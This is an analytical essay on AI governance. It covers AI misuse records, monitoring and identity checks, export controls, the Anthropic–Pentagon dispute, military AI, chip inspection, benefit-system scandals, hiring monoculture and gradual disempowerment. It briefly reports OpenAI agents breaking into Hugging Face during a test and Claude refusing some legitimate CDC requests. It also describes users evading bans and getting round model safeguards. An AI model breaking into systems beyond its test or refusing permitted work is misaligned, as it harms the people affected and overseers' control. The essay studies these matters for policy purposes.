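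Other results were more favourable to AI. Of the people who had it, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

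The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

But the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or applying it to models connected to specialised biology tools. Anthropic thinks Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but says it can't give the same assurance about today's models. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder than the trial, which gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some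 of the steps.

### Why closed models dominate the record

Apart from Google's, all these cases involve closed models, partly because only their developers have records to search. Even those records show only part of what a user does. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that the groups it banned were increasingly using several models. One Chinese user building targeting software for electronic warfare ran a private model alongside Claude. A group in Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic says that by the time it banned the group, the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

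The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and aren't typical. Reporting a spy it caught makes the company look vigilant, and the spies it missed go unreported. The record is therefore good evidence that these kinds of misuse happen, but it can't show how common they are.

### Agents that nobody was misusing

A lawfully trained model can also do harm that no user intends, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Compute rules cover OpenAI, but a report on a training run can't show what agents will do in a particular test months later. Bans and identity checks didn't apply either, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Stronger barriers around the test and people ready to stop it could have helped.

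### Monitoring and bans

The companies defend against misuse by customers mainly by watching accounts and closing those that break the rules. Automatic filters called classifiers scan requests and answers and block or flag the suspicious ones. Investigators can then examine the whole account. These measures have some effect, since they left the bird flu researcher with weak models and shut down GTG-1002's accounts.

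But banned users can open new accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes publicly available software that automatically registers premium AI accounts and passes the text-message check, and relay services that pool many accounts so that one person's requests are hard to pick out. Anthropic found that Alibaba was using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Some criminals use a genuine customer's account instead. A suspected member of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used an access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

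Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. To spot a scheme that unfolds over weeks, a company has to keep its customers' conversations and sometimes have staff read them. Some services offer "zero data retention", which means they store none of the content. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, but the chikungunya platform used it to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering its models' strongest biological abilities safely. It also says that AI providers will keep learning things about real-world threats that even governments don't know. This access is useful for catching weapons programmes, but it also lets a private company read the unpublished work of scientists who have done nothing wrong.

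Strict filters also hinder legitimate users, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. The figure comes from OpenAI's internal data and compares numbers of uses, so it is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Still, a filter that refused anything resembling a scam would also refuse someone who pasted in a suspicious message to ask whether it was real.

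### Identity checks and staged release

A provider can instead decide in advance who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers can't reliably detect users' intentions in highly technical fields, and that only approved users should get the strongest biological tools. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes a former US assistant defence secretary, now at the Council on Strategic Risks, who also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers.

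An identity check works best when users are lying about who they are. GTG-1002's operators said they worked for security companies, and asking for proof might have stopped them. The biologists were real scientists backed by real institutions, so the provider would have to judge what each institution intended to do with the research. Checks also shut out people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy, such as independent researchers or new security firms. Everyone else has to hand over documents that a thief could steal from the provider.

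Staged release applies the same idea to hacking. A developer first gives a new model to selected organisations so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Anthropic delayed the rollout of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared misuse. By September, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, but many cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging, although Mythos had far fewer users and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The head start also lasts only until open models catch up, which on recent evidence takes months. Meanwhile, companies outside the selected group have to defend themselves without the new model.

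Compute thresholds can help make such controls compulsory. Developers above the EU's threshold must reduce systemic risks, and restricting access is one way to do it. In the United States, the controls depend much more on companies' goodwill. After Anthropic's report came out, Common Dreams quoted Congressman Greg Casar complaining that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

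### The directive of 12 June 2026

A government can also cut off access to a finished model by treating its use as an export, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive on 12 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban on foreign users covered those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it couldn't single out the foreign users. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* adds that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off its own customers too. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)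 called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the law firm knows of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Express Tribune reported. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but its own threat reports describe people repeatedly getting round safeguards, so a government that withdrew a model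 every time would soon leave few available. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether this weakness was worse than the others.

The government later relented, but the episode showed how quickly it could act on a closed model. Within hours, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model, which no training threshold could have achieved. Every legitimate customer lost access without warning.

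Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Taken literally, the directive barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American extortionist. It did not cover the Opus models, which were used in much of the misuse that Anthropic later disclosed. Many of the foreign users who worried Anthropic most were already using American servers and false identities to conceal themselves, so only a strict check on every customer would have had much chance of stopping them. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

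## Do compute rules bind governments and armed forces?

Washington was using its power over a company when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Very few rules on AI or compute restrict what a government does with its own models and chips, mainly because legislators exempted defence and national security. Even without that exemption, a compute rule would miss many of the AI systems that armed forces use in combat because those systems are so small.

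### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies if the police start using a system built for the army, and a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties even if an army is among its customers. But a defence ministry could train a model for its own use with 10^26 FLOP without having to notify the European Commission.

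The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has exemptions that are at least as broad. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international law, including human rights. The exemption for national defence has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

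California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. The state could not have done much more, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations without Congress's consent. New York's RAISE Act has the same limit. A company that trains a frontier model still counts as a developer when the Pentagon is its customer, but California's law does not require it to assess what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model.

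Chip controls affect armed forces, but only foreign ones. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 largely to slow the modernisation of China's military, and those rules do not limit how many chips the Pentagon can buy.

### Small models in Ukraine and Gaza

Radio jamming is the main reason that drones in Ukraine carry AI. A pilot who flies a small attack drone by video link often loses the signal in the last few hundred metres. Software on the drone can keep the target in view and finish the approach without it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they can run them on cheap chips and update them quickly.

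Israel's target-selection software in Gaza processes lists of people instead of video. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, cited six Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that a system called Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and had flagged as many as 37,000 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

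| System | Model | Hardware | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance kits for Ukrainian drones | Small image-recognition networks | A small computer on the drone. The Pentagon paid for 33,000 kits from the company Auterion in 2025, at about $1,500 each | The pilot chooses the target and the software follows it |
| Russia's V2U attack drone | Undisclosed | An Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars | According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drone can find and choose targets by itself |
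| Lavender | A scoring model trained on data about known militants, according to +972 | Undisclosed | An officer approved each target, sometimes after about 20 seconds, according to +972. The army says analysts check each one independently |

Ukraine got its information on the V2U from captured wreckage, which is good evidence of the hardware but weaker evidence of how the drone behaves in flight.

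The armed forces haven't published the training compute for any of these systems, but a civilian model gives an idea of the scale. YOLOv8s, a popular open model that finds objects in pictures, has 11 million parameters and uses about 29 billion operations per image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as running the model does. For 500 passes through a standard set of 118,000 photographs, that comes to

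3 × (29 × 10^9) × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about two million times the compute needed to train this model. One H100 could train it in three hours, and a Jetson Orin can run it on live video. American export controls have barred such chips from Russia since 2022, but Russian drones still contain them. A few thousand small modules are much easier to smuggle than a data centre's worth of large ones.

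Scoring people takes even less computation. If Lavender had a million weights, which is only a guess, one H100 could score all 2.3 million people in Gaza in about a hundredth of a second. The officers who spoke to +972 said the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean it wrongly marked some 3,700 people. On their account, the harm came from the army's decision to act on the list after very brief checks, and a limit on computation would not have changed that.

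### Where armed forces need large models

Intelligence and planning work is different, because a general-purpose language model can read reports in many languages and draft options for a commander. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude in American defence and security agencies. The American military says that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

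A government can use such a model with classified information without training one itself. The developer or a contractor installs a copy of the model on a classified network. When an analyst asks a question, software searches the agency's files and adds the relevant passages to the request, so the model can use them even though they were not in its training data. The developer usually learns nothing about the results.

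This work needs many more chips than a drone does. Suppose an agency wanted a model to read the private messages and calls of 100 million people, at 5,000 tokens per person per day. If the model used 100 billion weights for each token, the daily total would be

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6 × 5,000) = 10^23 FLOP

That would keep about 2,300 H100 chips busy around the clock at 50% utilisation. An 8-billion-parameter model would need fewer than 200. Puri is therefore right to concede that compute rules can limit mass surveillance in principle, at least for the larger model. In practice, the chips would be in government data centres or with approved cloud providers, where the exemptions would apply.

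### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most governments don't train frontier models, so they depend on companies, which can set terms. The clearest test of those terms came in 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

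In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. In February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later said that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

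Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon for a think tank close to the administration, arguing that commanders face uncertainty whenever a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

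Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing surveillance law was written before AI could combine so much information about so many people. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

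Anthropic's argument about reliability is persuasive for the models of the time, but it will weaken as models improve. The argument about surveillance would still hold for a perfectly reliable model. The government's principle is also serious, since few people would want a company to overrule an elected government on ordinary military decisions. But "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Anthropic complained that the law had gaps.

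Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one statute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may use it.

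Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

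### What a contract can limit

The two courts also looked at different restrictions. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a promise in a contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means. Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery. The department's version of Claude recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an agency had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

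The appeals court's majority relied instead on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. These are part of the model, so they work even on a classified network. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a customer can test for such refusals in advance. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic has a hidden way to interfere afterwards.

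A supplier has more control when the work runs on its own servers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. But the company acted only after these reports, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

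A refusal also has little effect if other companies will accept the work. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. A government that disliked every company's terms could run an open-weight model instead.

### Treaty talks and domestic rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The draft text covers weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. It sets no compute threshold, so it could cover a drone with a $300 computer. A ban based on this definition would apply to the V2U if Ukraine's description is right. It probably wouldn't apply to the Ukrainian kits, since a pilot chooses the target, or to Lavender, since an officer approved each name.

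The talks work by consensus, which lets any one country block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But the resolution is not binding, and several major military powers, including the United States and Russia, have resisted a new treaty. No such treaty was in force when the negotiators' mandate ran out at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

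Even a treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a pilot to approve an attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. A treaty could still help by requiring armies to record who approved each attack and giving courts and allies a standard to apply.

Domestic rules can take effect sooner. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

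Procurement rules are probably the most practical of these tools, because they apply to a model of any size and the buyer can refuse to pay. Hegseth's order of January 2026 shows how quickly one instruction can change every AI contract. A defence ministry could use the same method to require independent testing, logs and human approval of targets. But the ministry would be restraining itself, and a new minister could withdraw the instruction just as quickly. Congress could make such conditions last by writing them into law. The courts have done less so far. Judge Lin protected a supplier from retaliation but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and neither court ruled on whether AI surveillance or autonomous weapons are lawful.

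### Could inspectors count military chips?

A treaty that limited large training runs would have to cover military data centres, or governments could move the runs there. The best argument that this is possible starts from the number of chips a large run needs. A 10^26 FLOP run that keeps 20,000 H100 chips busy for nearly four months would take more than six years on 1,000 hidden chips. Inspectors would therefore only have to find collections of chips large enough to finish such a run in a practical amount of time.

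Governments could look for undeclared chips without entering a secret site. Barnett suggests using satellite images, analysis of power supplies, and records that track chips from the factory to the buyer. Since very few factories make advanced chips, governments could compare the number produced with the number at declared sites and investigate the difference. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that infrared cameras can detect the heat from undeclared data centres. If rivals trusted no monitoring device, Barnett suggests, as a last resort, that the owner switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would learn nothing about the data, but the owner could not use the chips.

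The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their nuclear forces in the START treaties, despite their deep distrust of each other. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections of AI today, but might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

These methods work much better for large sites than for small ones. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, which used an average of about 150 kilowatts. That would be easy to hide on a military base, whereas the 20,000-chip cluster uses over 25 megawatts. Power use also doesn't show whether a site is running AI training, weather forecasting or nuclear simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. More precise tools, such as chips that securely report how many operations they have run, don't yet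 exist in a form that would satisfy a rival government. Ansari cites an estimate that these tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

Governments have several reasons to refuse inspection and disclosure. A military data centre may hold intelligence files and war plans, and an inspector with access could try to steal them or plant a device. An enemy could use even a list of sites to choose bombing targets. A government may also want its rivals to overestimate what it has. Barnett warns that governments which expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and that those which bar inspectors from military data centres may also bar them from classified research programmes. A government with no secret programme has the related problem of proving this without opening the places where one would be.

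Even if governments accepted inspections, inspectors might stop a government from secretly training a frontier model but still fail to detect it using one, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The nuclear precedent has weakened as well. New START, the last of the treaties, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

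## Which harms come from the spread of AI rather than from any one model?

Civilian agencies can also do great harm with very little computation. Two of the best-documented cases come from benefit offices, and one of them involved no AI.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and claimants must report their earnings for each one. From 2015, the welfare agency checked those reports against annual income figures from the tax office. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

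Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people whose income never changes. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while claiming benefit in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software wrongly finds undeclared earnings in the 13 fortnights on benefit, and the agency demands money back. Claimants then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

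In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It blamed ministers who wanted savings and officials who went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis. Even if each person's debt took 100 operations to calculate, all the debts together would have taken about 4 × 10^7, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

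From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had picked them. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. If officials found a mistake as small as a missing signature, the tax office could demand a whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

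Parliamentary inquiries in 2020 and 2024 mainly blamed people and laws. Parliament had passed an all-or-nothing repayment rule, tax officials treated families as fraudsters, and judges upheld the repayment demands for years. Officials used the model to help choose which families to look at, but the harsh repayments began before it was in use, so it didn't cause the scandal.

### What makes a risk structural?

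Replacing one official would probably have changed little in either country, because ministers, managers and courts were all pushing in the same direction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that people who study AI risk tend to overlook structural risks like this. They usually ask who misused a system or which system malfunctioned, and so look only at the last step before the harm. A structural risk arises when technology changes people's incentives, or when existing incentives shape how people use technology. It would stay much the same if any one person behaved better. The paper compares it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

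Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They worried that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

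Harm from the spread of AI does not begin at any particular amount of training compute. Suppose two companies each train the same model with 10^24 FLOP, and one sells it to three employers while the other sells it to 30,000. A flaw in the second company's model would affect far more people. Goemans and colleagues make the same point about monoculture and about chain reactions among AI agents, which nobody can predict by examining one model.

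### Can a more accurate algorithm make hiring worse?

Many employers screen job applications with software from the same few companies. If the software wrongly rejects someone, every employer that uses it may make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

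Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Suppose a recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures come from the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

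| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 1.239, less than the 1.241 they would have had with two recruiters. Recruiters make different mistakes, so if one overlooks the best candidate, the other may hire them. When both firms use the algorithm, they share one list, and the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on it. The best candidate then ends up without a job 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both firms use recruiters.

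The loss in this example is only about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another case with three candidates, and with three firms the average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. In their model, an accurate enough algorithm beats separate recruiters even when every firm uses it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the damage. They assume that no candidate has negative value and that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Under these assumptions, self-interested firms together still get at least half of the best possible total value. The authors find this reassuring, but losing half the value would be very bad, and the total doesn't show which applicants get rejected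 everywhere.

### Who gets rejected everywhere?

If 20 employers judge applicants independently and each interviews the top quarter, an average applicant has a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of being rejected by all of them. If all 20 use the same ranking, the chance is 75%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers that each picked a language model at random from a set made by several companies. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, though some may have been unsuitable, since every employer was filling the same job. The paper also found that models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers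 more often, even when different companies had made them.

The best evidence from real applicants predates language models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and compared their results with those of at least 50 current employees. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, pymetrics recommended 4% for none of them, more than chance would predict. In the researchers' simulations, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs each before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

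For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an older experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections were distributed as if each company had decided independently. This supports the idea that the shared supplier caused the difference, although the two datasets cover different jobs and countries. The researchers also counted every missing recommendation as a rejection, even though employers could still interview those applicants. When they ran a sample of applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Few people were shut out completely, but some had to apply for many more jobs.

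Small language models could spread the problem further. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters choose between invented applicants, before and after post-training. In this stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs but also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants that every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the share that every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and sex.

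These decisions were simulated, and a real employer may use a model as only one step in hiring. But the final run took very little computation, about 24 hours on one H100 chip. The largest of the ten models would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, if it used all its parameters for every token.

### Could people gradually lose influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. People have influence through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because a state can't run without taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

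If AI does more of the work that people do now, institutions have less reason to look after people. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that automates them, which can then use its profits to lobby for laws that favour more automation. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may care less about educating citizens or listening to them. Each change makes the others harder to resist. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their societies this way, and in the worst case struggle to get food and energy even in a rich economy.

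*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully automated companies. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still nominally doing it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the only driver of events and leave out the people who would resist. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers can organise, voters can turn against AI, and fear of these outcomes can change policy before they happen. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that automated policing and surveillance could eventually make protest useless. But that would happen late in the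 process, and people could object much earlier, while governments still depend on them.

The comparison with oil states has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with large oil revenues often become less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people even when the government needs their taxes less.

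The evidence for the long-run claim is very weak. It consists of historical comparisons and arguments about incentives, and nobody has observed a society losing control in this way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even within armed forces, the idea still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, and warns that people may not notice the loss until it has happened. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a lack of visible harm is consistent with both the theory and the view that nothing is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major company decisions that AI makes, which would at least show whether the process had begun.

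### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

Labour displacement is the part of this argument with the best data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, draws on payroll records covering millions of American workers. It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. The economists' August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

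A 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed group, the gap would be 19%. Much of the gap can also come from companies hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

One explanation is that AI does well at the routine work companies used to give beginners, while experienced staff know things that models haven't learned. Sceptics point to several other causes:

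- **Interest rates** rose sharply from March 2022, and companies that had borrowed cheaply to expand cut back.
- **Technology companies** hired too many people during the pandemic. Advertised software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.
- **An American tax change** in 2022 made companies spread the cost of software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive in the short term.

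Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same company, which controls for anything that affects all its staff equally, and found a similar pattern outside technology jobs. This makes the three alternatives less convincing as a full explanation but doesn't rule them out, because a company short of money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

Findings from other countries also conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, when the models were much weaker, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get a first job, but the size of the effect is uncertain. These data do not show that human labour as a whole is becoming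 unnecessary.

### Would a cap or tax on compute help?

Compute rules can have some effect on these harms. Every use of AI needs chips, so limiting the total number would make AI scarcer and slow its spread, giving workers longer to retrain and institutions longer to adapt. This is the defenders' argument about gaining time, applied to a whole economy. The delay might be short, though. If the compute needed for a given task fell threefold each year, the same chips could do nine times as much work after two years.

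A cap also can't distinguish a hospital from a benefit office that wrongly accuses its claimants. When chips are scarce, the customers who drop out are those for whom the computation isn't worth the higher price. Many harmful uses would survive because they need so little. Suppose an employer has a 30-billion-parameter model read a million job applications of 1,500 tokens each:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × (10^6 × 1,500) = 9 × 10^19 FLOP

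One H100 chip at 50% utilisation could do that in 51 hours, for about $150 at $3 an hour. Doubling the price of compute would add $150, far less than the cost of having people read the applications. A laboratory running large simulations to find new drugs would pay much more. The cap might even increase monoculture, because fewer companies could afford to train their own models.

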